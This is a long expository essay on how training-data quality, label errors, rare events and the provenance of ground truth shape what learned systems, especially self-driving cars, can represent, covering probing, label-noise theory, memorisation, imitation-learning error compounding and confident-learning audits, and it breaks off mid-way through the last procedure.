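# How training data quality and ground truth shape what learned systems represent

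## What it means for a system to represent something, and where its ground truth comes from

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so the examples limit what it can learn. If two situations look alike in the data, or look different but always carry the same label, training does not teach the system to tell them apart. Researchers who study training data quality try to find where that limit lies in practice: how many examples a system needs, how far wrong labels distort what it learns, and what happens when the data leave out an important situation. Self-driving cars are a good case to study because ordinary driving yields very few examples of the most dangerous situations, and because a car has to anticipate other road users whose intentions no sensor can measure.

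Most of these systems learn by supervised training. Engineers collect inputs, such as camera images, and label each one with the answer they want, such as "cyclist". A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable weights, computes an answer for each input. A loss function expresses the gap between answer and label as a single number, and the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce this number. After many repetitions the network's answers mostly agree with the labels, and the engineers hope that they will also be right for new inputs. Because the loss measures only agreement with the labels, training pushes the network towards a wrong label just as strongly as towards a correct one.

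### Representations and probes

A network computes layers of intermediate numbers between its input and output, called its internal activity. A representation is internal activity that encodes features of a trained system's input and that its outputs depend on. Engineers often apply the word to any intermediate activity, whether or not the outputs depend on it, a usage the philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, considers too loose to be useful. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state R to represent a feature z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

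"Information" here means mutual information, I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R), which is the uncertainty about z minus the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Carrying information about something is, on its own, a weak requirement for representing it. Yetman gives the example of a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating with the map uses only its information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

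To find out whether a network encodes a particular fact, researchers train a second, much simpler model, called a probe, to read that fact off the internal activity. Suppose a driving network receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars and puts out steering and acceleration. Does it encode where the car in the next lane will be in two seconds? Its outputs never state this. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, test for it by laying a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each 12.5 metres wide, around the ego vehicle (the vehicle that the driving system controls, as against the other road users). They run the trained network on recorded scenes, leave its weights alone, and save the activity h at a chosen layer. The recording supplies the cell that the neighbouring car really occupied two seconds later. The probe then has the form

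ẑ = softmax(Wh + b),

which means that it computes one weighted sum of the activity for each of the 64 cells and turns the sums into probabilities. Only W and b change during its training. If the probe picks the right cell in new scenes, the information was there, and in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract.

A raw score from such a test means little, because a probe can do well by extrapolating from the car's present position, which is already in the input. Jeon and colleagues therefore train an identical probe on the raw input and report the difference between the two scores. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews other checks, such as probing a network with random weights. Another check, from Hewitt and Liang, is to train the probe on random labels that it can only memorise. If it does nearly as well on those, its success on the real labels reflects the probe's own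 capacity. A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

A probe cannot establish that the network uses the information. Researchers fit the probe after the network has been trained, and the fitting does not involve what the network does with its activity. A driving network could carry the neighbour's future position through to its last layer and still steer by the lane markings alone. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a linguistic property never varied in a model's training data, so it could not help with the task, yet a probe learned to predict the property from the model's activity. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 paper on image networks that count objects, reports that altering some internal activity changed the network's answer, even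 though a probe recovered little about the count from that activity.

Testing whether a network uses decodable information requires an intervention. Jeon and colleagues take the probe's weights for a different grid cell, add them to the network's internal features for the neighbouring car, and run the later layers on the altered features. A second probe, fitted to the ego vehicle's future position, shows whether the plan changes in response. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls everything decodable "represented" and treats use as a separate matter. The stricter definition above requires both, and a successful probe is evidence only that the information can be decoded.

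### Four properties of a dataset

In safety engineering, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) lists four desired properties of training data: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) bases its data requirements on the same four. A slightly different list works better for examining what a system can represent: amount, label accuracy, relevance to the task, and coverage. Coverage is how far the training data include the situations the system will meet in use, and it includes both completeness and balance.

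A dataset can have any three of these properties and lack the fourth. Two hundred perfectly labelled images from the car's own camera, spread carefully over streets, seasons and times of day, fall short only in amount. Labels can be inaccurate in a dataset of any size. AMLAS gives the example of a requirement to locate every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, with annotators told to mark the point of the body closest to the roadway. If they mark the middle of the body instead, the label for someone reaching an arm into the road is too far from the traffic. Drone footage of exactly the streets, weather and events that the car will encounter could be plentiful and perfectly labelled but still lack relevance, because no car camera sees the road from that angle. German road signs as training data for British roads, the example in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, fail on relevance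 more obviously, but they also fail on coverage. Millions of well-labelled miles from the right car in the right city may still lack coverage because they contain no young child crossing in front of a fast-moving vehicle, which AMLAS gives as a case where gathering the data is not practicable.

Coverage is the hardest of the four to check because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added factor. AMLAS gives the example of a modest road-sign reader, for which 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations, not counting factors such as dirt on the lens. Most combinations are unremarkable, but some are rare situations, which occur so infrequently in normal use that ordinary data collection yields few or no examples. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at the robotaxi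 company Waymo for unusual and difficult scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the original total.

Poor coverage also lets a model learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label refers to. If every pedestrian in a dataset is on a zebra crossing, the stripes predict "pedestrian" about as well as the person does, so minimizing the loss does not favor detecting the person over detecting the stripes.

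The amount of data is much easier to handle, and researchers summarise its effect with a scaling law, a fitted curve (usually a power law) that relates error to the amount of data, model size or computation. For data alone, a common form is E(D) = E∞ + A·D^(−α), where D is the number of examples, E∞ is the error that no amount of data removes, and A and α are fitted constants. With α = 0.1, doubling the data reduces the error above E∞ by about 7%. D only counts examples, so an hour recorded on an empty motorway adds as much to it as an hour recorded outside a school.

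### Where ground truth comes from

Ground truth is the record that people treat as correct when they train or score a system. The record may be wrong despite its name, and the term's history partly explains this mismatch. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces the phrase to an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth. He finds the technical sense in American intelligence documents from 1964 on aerial reconnaissance, where it meant the actual state of the terrain beneath an aircraft's sensors. By 1965 the term was in print in civilian remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. To collect ground truth, someone walked into a field and noted which crop was growing there.

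The term "ground truth" later spread to any trusted data used to calibrate a model or an algorithm. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil‑Fournier and Parikka, 2020) describes how, in machine vision, the reference shifted from the physical ground to the surface of the image. An annotator who labels a pedestrian, for example, checks the picture and never visits the street. Doubts about the term arose early. Woodhouse quotes a 1972 NASA report in which Roger Hoffer observed that collection errors had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and suggested "surface observations" instead. Woodhouse interprets the term as "accepted reference value", a phrase from measurement theory, and this is the safest way to read it wherever it occurs.

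How a reference value can go wrong depends heavily on who or what produced it. Some ground truth is measured fact, such as the distance to a lorry from a laser scanner, but even then people make choices. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) cites a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars in which a crater counted as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. A recent crater with no earlier image was therefore probably labelled "not fresh".

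Other ground truth is human judgement, and sometimes no further fact would settle the matter. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* gives the example of a person walking astride a bicycle, who could be labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist. Annotators have to choose a label, and the dataset then records their choice as if it were an observation. Högberg and colleagues describe a case where such a decision can no longer be seen in the data. A widely used mushroom dataset has the labels "edible" and "poisonous", and its makers labelled every species of unknown edibility "poisonous" without recording which ones they were.

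A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one of interest. For example, a health insurer that wants to find the patients who most need care may only have records of what each patient's care cost. Even accurate cost figures can be the wrong thing for a model to learn. Finally, a label may be the output of another model. Such labels are easy to produce at any scale, but a model trained on them also learns the first model's mistakes.

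Label errors can also be random or systematic. Random label error is equally likely whatever the example contains, as when an annotator's finger slips on one frame in fifty. Systematic label error recurs for a recognisable kind of example, as when the instructions don't mention people on scooters and every annotator marks them as ordinary pedestrians. A system can learn systematic errors because something in the input predicts them, and if the same annotators labelled the test data, the system scores better for having learned them. Labels from another model are especially prone to systematic error, since the same software tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs.

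### Three driving tasks and the ground truth for each

Engineers traditionally build a separate module for each of three driving tasks: perceiving the car's surroundings, predicting what other road users will do, and planning the car's path. End-to-end systems instead train one network from sensor input to driving action or planned path. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that many of these systems still compute objects and maps along the way, so the three tasks remain useful for asking what a system has learned, even when it has no separate module for each.

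For perception, the ground truth is usually a set of three-dimensional boxes that human annotators draw around objects in camera images or in the cloud of points from a laser scanner. Each box has a position, a size, a heading and a class. Drawing a box takes judgement, because the scanner may measure only part of the object. If a parked van is half hidden behind a hedge, for example, the scanner may return points from only one corner, and the annotator has to estimate where the rest of the van ends.

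Labeling data for prediction doesn't require guessing at intentions, because the sensors record where everyone goes over the next few seconds, but the volume of data makes it difficult. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public dataset of 574 hours of traffic at ten frames per second, or about 20 million frames, many of them with dozens of road users. Drawing boxes by hand at that scale was too expensive. Several earlier datasets had used the output of the car's own real-time perception as ground truth, including its errors.

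Ettinger and colleagues turned to offboard labelling, which produces labels after the drive with software that uses both earlier and later sensor frames. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. A detector proposes boxes in every frame, and a tracker links the boxes that belong to one object. A classifier then uses the whole track to determine whether the object ever moved. For a stationary object, the software merges the laser points from all frames, often from several sides as the car drove past, and fits a single box. For a moving object, it slides a window along the track and refines each box using the frames before and after, which may smooth out a real swerve along with the false jitter. The networks that do this learned from existing box labels, so their output still depends on human judgement. The resulting track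 also records only the future that happened, although the driver at the junction might as reasonably have turned left.

For planning, the most common ground truth is what a human driver did. Training a system to copy recorded actions is called behaviour cloning, and Guan and colleagues trace it from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, which did the same with a modern network on real roads. The recorded action is a proxy label for a good action, which is one reason it matters who was driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used only recordings of Waymo's human safety drivers, as a quality measure. Sometimes the actions aren't recorded. The dataset of Ettinger and colleagues contains positions but no steering or pedal data, so Jeon and colleagues had to calculate the actions from the motion.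 Recorded actions can also conflict, because drivers turn left at a fork on one day and right on another, and a network can't learn which turn to predict unless its input includes the route.

Xu and colleagues replace the single recorded path with expert ratings. At selected moments in difficult scenes, raters score three different five-second paths from 0 to 10. A planner scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly, whether or not the driver took that path.

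This is still open-loop evaluation, which scores predictions against a recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the system's decisions change the vehicle's motion and what its sensors receive next, as *CriticalScenes* (2026) explains. A typical closed-loop simulator controls the other road users with an algorithm, which may make them behave unrealistically. *DriveE2E* (2025) instead replays their recorded tracks while the ego vehicle drives freely. Their movements are real, but they do not react, so a car behind will keep to its recorded speed even if the ego vehicle brakes.

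## Theory: what data size, label errors and rarity should do

Researchers can calculate some of the effects of wrong labels, scarce data and missing situations before training a network. The calculations rest on assumptions that real driving data often break, so the limits of each result matter as well as its predictions.

### Random errors blur the score, systematic errors move the target

Suppose a system sorts image patches into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and annotators flip each label by accident with probability ρ, whatever the patch shows. Let e be the system's true error rate. When the label is right, which happens with probability 1 − ρ, the system disagrees with it with probability e. When the label is wrong, the system disagrees with it exactly when the system is right, which has probability 1 − e. Together,

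measured error = (1 − ρ)e + ρ(1 − e) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

At ρ = 0.2, true errors of 5% and 10% are measured as 23% and 26%. Both systems look much worse than they are, but the better one still gets the better score, as it does for any pair of systems when ρ is below one half. So a learner that minimizes measured error also minimizes true error.

Detecting the gap between the two systems now takes more data, because the gap has shrunk from five points to three and sampling noise falls only with the square root of the number of examples. A gap that has shrunk to 1 − 2ρ of its original size takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples to detect, which is 2.8 times as many at ρ = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so more data doesn't help.

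This argument counts mistakes, whereas networks minimise a smooth loss that stands in for the count. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that equal flip rates merely rescale and shift the count of mistakes, but most smooth losses lack this property. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, repair them. For equal flip rates, their corrected loss for a prediction t and a recorded label y is

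ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ)·ℓ(t, y) − ρ·ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − 2ρ),

where −y is the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. The division by 1 − 2ρ magnifies the sampling noise, which is where the extra data requirement comes from.

Flip rates are often unequal, because annotators miss pedestrians more often than they mark ones that aren't there. If they miss 30% of pedestrians and never mark a false one, the best possible classifier for the recorded labels reports a pedestrian only when the true probability is above 0.5/0.7, or about 71%, instead of 50%. Collecting more labels of the same kind moves the learned threshold closer to 71%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the loss restores the correct threshold. In this example, the weights are 0.65 for a missed pedestrian and 0.35 for a false alarm.

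Systematic errors do more damage. Suppose, as before, that annotators mark scooter riders as ordinary pedestrians, and that scooter riders are 2% of road users. Measured against those labels, a system that labels everyone correctly has an error of 2%, while one that copies the annotators' mistake has an error of zero. The worse system therefore ranks higher, and collecting more labels from the same annotators would not correct the ranking.

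The effect of label errors depends on how concentrated they are. If each kind of example x has its own flip rate ρ(x), the answer that best fits the labels is true where ρ(x) is below one half and false where it is above. A dataset with 2% of its labels wrong may therefore teach a network nothing false if the errors are spread out, but it may teach the network that scooter riders are walking if the errors are concentrated on them. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the corrected loss to flip rates that vary between examples, and *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reviews corrections of this type. These corrections require the flip rate for each kind of example, so someone must already have noticed that scooter riders are often mislabeled.

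### One recorded future out of several

Perfectly accurate labels can also mislead a network if one situation has several reasonable outcomes. Say a builder's skip stands in the middle of a wide road. Half of drivers pass with the centre of their car 3 metres to the left of it and half pass 3 metres to the right, and nothing in the input reveals which way a given driver will go. A network that has to predict a single sideways position c, and trains on squared error, has an average loss of

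½(c − 3)² + ½(c + 3)² = c² + 9.

The loss is lowest at c = 0, the middle of the skip, where it is 9. Each of the two paths that drivers take has a loss of 18. If 70% of drivers pass on the left, the best prediction moves only 1.2 metres to the left, and a car of ordinary width still hits the skip. In general, the prediction that minimises squared error is the mean of the outcomes recorded for that input.

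Trained trajectory predictors average over possible manoeuvres when they can output only one path. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), a network with one output path at a junction predicted roughly the average of going straight on and turning right. With two output paths it separated the manoeuvres, and with four it also split "straight on" into a fast and a slow version. The review *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction For Autonomous Driving Applications* (2019) describes this averaging as a general weakness of single-path predictors.

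The averaging depends on the choice of loss. With absolute distance instead of squared distance, every position between the two paths ties for the lowest loss in the 50:50 case. In the 70:30 case, the best single prediction is the left-hand path, which avoids the skip but is wrong for the 30% of drivers who go right.

Predicting a distribution helps because the network can assign probability to more than one position. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the network assigned to the position the driver took. Suppose drivers scatter by about half a metre around each of the two paths. The best single bell curve is centred on the skip, with a standard deviation of 3 metres and an average loss of 2.53. Two narrow bell curves, one on each side, have an average loss of 1.42 and put almost no probability on the skip. Each recording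 contains only one outcome, but over many similar recordings half of the outcomes fall on each side, and the loss is lowest when the prediction matches those proportions. A planner that receives such a prediction about an oncoming car can allow for both paths.

Distributions are harder to score. A common measure, described in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), is the distance from the recorded path to the closest of the k paths a network predicts. The other k − 1 paths don't affect the score, however unrealistic they are. Scoring only the most probable path, according to the 2018 trajectory work, favours networks with a single output, including those that predict unrealistic averages.

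A network that can represent several outcomes may fail to learn all of them. A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, which in principle lets it reproduce any mixture of behaviours. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that a standard diffusion policy suppressed some of the behaviours people had demonstrated to a robot. A change to the training restored them, and the robot then split its actions evenly between its two hands on two real-world tasks. However, its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other.

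It is also unclear how often averaging is the main problem. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared policies on common robotics benchmarks and found that the success of diffusion and similar methods does not come from capturing several behaviours. A simple two-step regression essentially matched one of the leading methods. I expect averaging to matter more in driving, where the average of two safe paths can be a collision, but results from robotics benchmarks can't confirm or rule that out.

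### Why rare examples have to be memorised

Sometimes a dataset contains only one example of a situation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that a learner may have to memorise such examples to get close to the best achievable accuracy. Memorising has an exact meaning here. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is the difference

Pr[answer yᵢ after training on everything] − Pr[answer yᵢ after training on everything except example i].

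If the difference is large, the system gives the label only because it saw that very example.

Feldman's model has N kinds of example. Each kind has one true label, which the learner cannot work out from the other kinds, and a frequency α that the learner does not know. In a long-tailed distribution, rare kinds together make up a large share of the total probability, so a dataset of n examples includes many kinds that appear exactly once. Some have a frequency of around 1/n and will keep appearing when the system is used. Others are far rarer and are in the dataset by luck, so memorising them brings almost no benefit. The learner can't tell the two groups apart because it has seen each kind only once.

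It can only go by the average. The expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

and Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of single examples that it gets wrong. For a number, take 50,000 kinds, 50,000 examples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Multiplying these gives eight percentage points of extra error for a learner that fits none of them. With ten equally common labels a guess is right one time in ten, which brings it down to the roughly seven points that Feldman reports, on top of a best achievable error of about 15%.

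This conflicts with the advice to ignore wrong labels. Suppose a driving dataset has one image of a person on stilts, correctly labelled "pedestrian", and one image of a horse-drawn cart, mislabelled "building". Nothing else in the data supports the correct label or contradicts the wrong one. A learner that memorises single examples will learn both labels, and one that ignores single examples will learn neither. An ordinary pedestrian mislabelled "pole" is a much easier case, because thousands of similar images with the right label outweigh the error. Random errors average out as the earlier formula predicts only when the data contain many similar examples, which rare cases lack.

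Feldman extends the theorem to wrong labels by multiplying the added error from not fitting an example by κ, the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. With two classes, a flip rate of 20% and no other information about the example, κ would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Memorising would therefore still reduce error on average, even though one in five memorised labels would be false. The benefit disappears as the flip rate approaches one half.

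*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains why software cannot easily separate useful single examples from mistaken ones. Removing either kind from the training data greatly changes the system's answer on that example, but a useful example also improves the answer on at least one test example. Engineers can detect that improvement only if the test set contains the same rare situation, which for driving will often be missing there too. A cleaning tool that deletes examples that are hard to fit is therefore likely to remove useful ones, such as the person on stilts, along with mistaken ones, such as the cart.

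There is some evidence that real networks behave as the theory predicts. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can influence the result, which rules out memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which a model trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8% for the same model trained without the limit. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. Feldman also cites other work which found that models trained this way make most of their errors on atypical examples and lose more accuracy on groups with few examples.

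The theorem matters little when the tail is thin, because few kinds then have a frequency near 1/n and τ₁ is negligible. It also assumes that the label of a rare kind is hard to infer from common ones. A network that has learned what people generally look like may recognise a person on stilts without having seen one, and so have no need to memorise an example. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman by arguing that memorised rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

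### The curse of rarity

A network can memorise a situation only if it occurs in the training data. If an event happens on average once in 10 million miles, independently of when it last happened, the probability that a dataset of 5.6 million miles contains none is e^(−0.56), or about 57%. A 95% chance of at least one example requires 30 million miles of driving, and an average of a hundred examples requires a billion.

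One such event may not matter much, but there are many kinds. If there are a thousand kinds, each as rare as this, a car meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average, but the 5.6 million miles still contain no examples of about 570 kinds. The calculation also assumes the rate is the same everywhere. If the event only happens on icy roads and the fleet drives in Phoenix, the fleet will almost certainly miss it, however far it drives.

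Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events are hard to learn from even when the dataset does contain them. They call this the curse of rarity. Training adjusts each weight of a network according to a gradient, which is the slope of the objective with respect to that weight, and it estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of n examples. Let Y be one example's contribution for one weight, and μ its average over all driving. Liu and Feng divide driving into ordinary events A and critical events B, where B makes up a share ρ_B of the examples, and make two assumptions. Writing 1_A and 1_B for indicators that equal 1 for examples of that type and 0 otherwise, these are:

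- E[Y·1_A] = 0, so that ordinary data contribute nothing on average.
- E[Y²·1_B] = ρ_B·E[Y²], so that a contribution's squared size does not depend on whether the event is rare.

They then compare two estimates of μ. One averages all n contributions. The other sets the contributions of ordinary events to zero before averaging. Both are right on average, but

variance using all data ≥ (1/ρ_B) × variance using rare events only.

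The proof starts from the per-example variance using rare events only, which is E[Y²·1_B] − μ². By the assumption about size, this equals ρ_B·E[Y²] − μ². Since ρ_B is below 1, the variance is at most ρ_B·(E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρ_B times the variance using all data. Using rare events only therefore reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ_B. That bound is a million if one example in a million is critical, and would be about 3,300 for scenes as common as the 0.03% of miles that Xu and colleagues kept from Waymo's logs.

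As events become rarer, the signal in an ordinary batch fades while the noise stays about the same. Liu and Feng write that the variance using all data will grow exponentially with rarity (which they define as the number of zeros in 1/ρ_B), provided that the variance using only rare events does not shrink. Under their own assumption about size, however, the variance using only rare events shrinks in proportion to ρ_B, so the exponential growth does not follow.

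Suppose each contribution has a typical size s and all rare events push the weight in the same direction. Then μ = ρ_B·s, while the noise in the batch average is about s/√n. The signal equals the noise once n reaches 1/ρ_B², which is a trillion examples for one-in-a-million events. With the ordinary contributions set to zero, the noise falls to √ρ_B·s/√n and a million examples are enough, about one of which will be critical. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the work, does mention the falling signal-to-noise ratio, which I think is the better way to state the problem.

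The assumption that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average is clearly wrong at the start of training, when the network has yet to learn what a lane or a car looks like. Bai, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2024) write in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* that ordinary samples dominate the gradients and bias a classifier towards them. If so, estimating the gradient from rare events alone changes its direction rather than just reducing noise, and pushes the network towards expecting every situation to be an emergency. The assumption fits better late in training, once the network has mastered ordinary driving and the contributions from ordinary data roughly cancel.

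Liu and Feng defend the assumption about size mainly for the beginning of training, when the weights are random and the network is equally wrong about everything. Later, the network makes small errors on ordinary examples and large ones on rare examples, so the rare contributions are bigger. If they are 100 times as big, their squares are 10,000 times as big, and the factor of a million drops to about 100. The two assumptions are therefore plausible at different stages of training, and the full 1/ρ_B is probably too pessimistic for most of it. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice. That is fair for the general point that ordinary data drown out rare events, but the size of the effect depends on both assumptions.

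One remedy they propose is to train only on rare events, which requires a definition of B. To learn how to avoid a crash, the network must be trained on near misses as well as crashes, because in a near miss the car did something right. The training data should include only the critical part of each recording, since the minutes before a crash may be entirely ordinary. Liu and Feng put the limit of existing methods for unbalanced data at about 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, while safety-critical driving tasks have more than a million. Bai and colleagues explain that repeating rare examples leads to overfitting on those few, while discarding ordinary ones loses information. Their method removes the obviously harmless examples and trains on the rest. They tested it on a simulated moon lander and walking robot, at ratios above 10,000 to one.

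Liu and Feng also suggest networks that generalise better from ordinary driving, and measures that make critical events less frequent, such as roadside sensors that cover blind corners. Engineers can also generate rare events in simulation. But reweighting cannot help with an event that is missing from the data, because no batch will contain it.

### Copied driving and the states nobody recorded

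Behaviour cloning leads a network into situations that are rare in its training data. A human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. When a network that copies the driver makes a small mistake and drifts, it meets a situation for which it had little or no training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose the network chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is as bad as possible. Over T steps, the network's expected total cost is then at most

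expert's cost + εT².

The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. Suppose ε = 0.001 and T = 300, which is 30 seconds of driving at ten decisions per second. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected number of spoiled steps would be 0.3. The bound is 90, nearly a third of the drive. Doubling the drive to a minute raises the bound to 360.

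A network with these numbers need not do that badly. If the first mistake ruins every step from then on, the chance of any mistake in 300 steps is 26% and the expected number of ruined steps is about 41. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem for which the formula gives about 37 mistakes with the same ε and T. The bound is tight in the sense that the expected number of mistakes in such problems grows with the square of T while εT is small.

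A driver can often recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues write u for the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the network's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, this bound is 1.5 steps instead of 90. Near a cliff edge, u may be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 90. To use this result, engineers have to measure and reduce ε in the situations the network reaches, which recordings of the expert do not contain.

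Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a network on recordings of the expert. They then let the network drive and save every situation it gets into. The expert supplies the right action for each one, and the engineers add these labels to the dataset, retrain on everything and repeat. Over the rounds, the data come to cover the situations that the network's mistakes lead to.

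Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A simple controller steered using a small version of the game image and trained on one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. When it trained only on a human expert's laps, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on the expert's play kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data had no examples of standing right next to one.

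DAgger's guarantee assumes that some network in the chosen family does well on all the collected data, and the number of rounds required grows roughly in proportion to T. DAgger also needs an expert who can label situations after the fact, and it requires letting a half-trained network drive. Letting it drive is harmless in a game, but on a public road it requires a safety driver and puts other people at risk.

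*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of recordings behaviour cloning requires can grow in proportion to T rather than T², which matches the best known guarantee for DAgger. To achieve this, behaviour cloning must train on the logarithmic loss (the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions) and use the same network at every step. The result also assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the family of networks includes one that copies the expert exactly. Human drivers satisfy neither condition very well, because they vary and react to things the car's sensors may not record, such as a nod from a pedestrian. For experts who vary, the paper shows that the T² growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

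Steering raises a further difficulty because an angle is continuous, so a network never matches it exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a copied policy's error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a deviation of one centimetre that grows by 2% per step reaches 3.8 metres after 300 steps. Their result covers systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance, and experts who act smoothly and predictably. In their simulation of such a system, a policy that applied no control had smaller errors than every learned policy.

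The proof assumes that the learner has no information about how the system responds to its actions, and that its policy is smooth and depends only on the current state. Policies that don't fit this description can do better, such as those that use action chunking, where the network outputs several actions to be carried out before the next observation. Diffusion policies also did better than plain regression in the simulation, even though there was only one behaviour to copy. This fits the finding in *Much Ado About Noising* that the advantage of diffusion policies has little to do with capturing several behaviours.

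Better data can also keep errors from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behaviour cloning works, with limited compounding, if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states and the expert steers back towards the intended path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies deliberate exploration during data collection as a remedy alongside chunking. For a driving company, a thousand flawless, nearly identical drives down the middle of a lane may be less useful than a smaller set in which the car sometimes wanders and the driver corrects it.

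## Audits and interviews: what real datasets get wrong or leave out

The calculations so far assume a known rate of wrong labels or a known frequency of rare situations. For a real dataset, researchers have to estimate these numbers with an audit, which compares the recorded data with a better reference. The reference may be a slower, more careful reading by people, a second sensor, or a direct measurement of something that the labels only approximate. Checking every record by hand is usually too expensive, so auditors first need a way to choose which ones to check.

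### How confident learning finds suspicious labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find suspicious labels using only the recorded labels and any classifier's predicted probability for each class.

1. Split the data into four parts, train the classifier on three of them and let it predict the fourth. Rotate until every example has a prediction from a classifier that never trained on it.
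2. For each class j, average the predicted probability of j over all examples with the label j. This average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. Count an example as belonging to class j if its predicted probability of j is at least tⱼ. If it reaches several thresholds, use the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Tabulate recorded labels against these classes, and scale each label's counts up to the number of examples that carry it. The table estimates how often annotators confuse each pair of classes.
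5. Rank the examples by how far the probability of the recorded label falls below that of the best alternative. Remove or review as many from the top as the table implies.

The thresholds matter because classifiers are more confident about some classes than others. Suppose the average probability is 0.9 for images labelled "pedestrian" but only 0.55 for images labelled "cyclist". An image labelled "pedestrian" with a probability of 0.6 for cyclist reaches the cyclist threshold and is a suspect, but an image labelled "cyclist" with a probability of 0.6 for pedestrian is not, because 0.6 is below the pedestrian average of 0.9. Taking the most probable class would flag both. If 760 of 1,000 images labelled "pedestrian" count as pedestrians, 40 as cyclists and 200 as neither, step 4 scales the 40 up to an estimated 50 errors.

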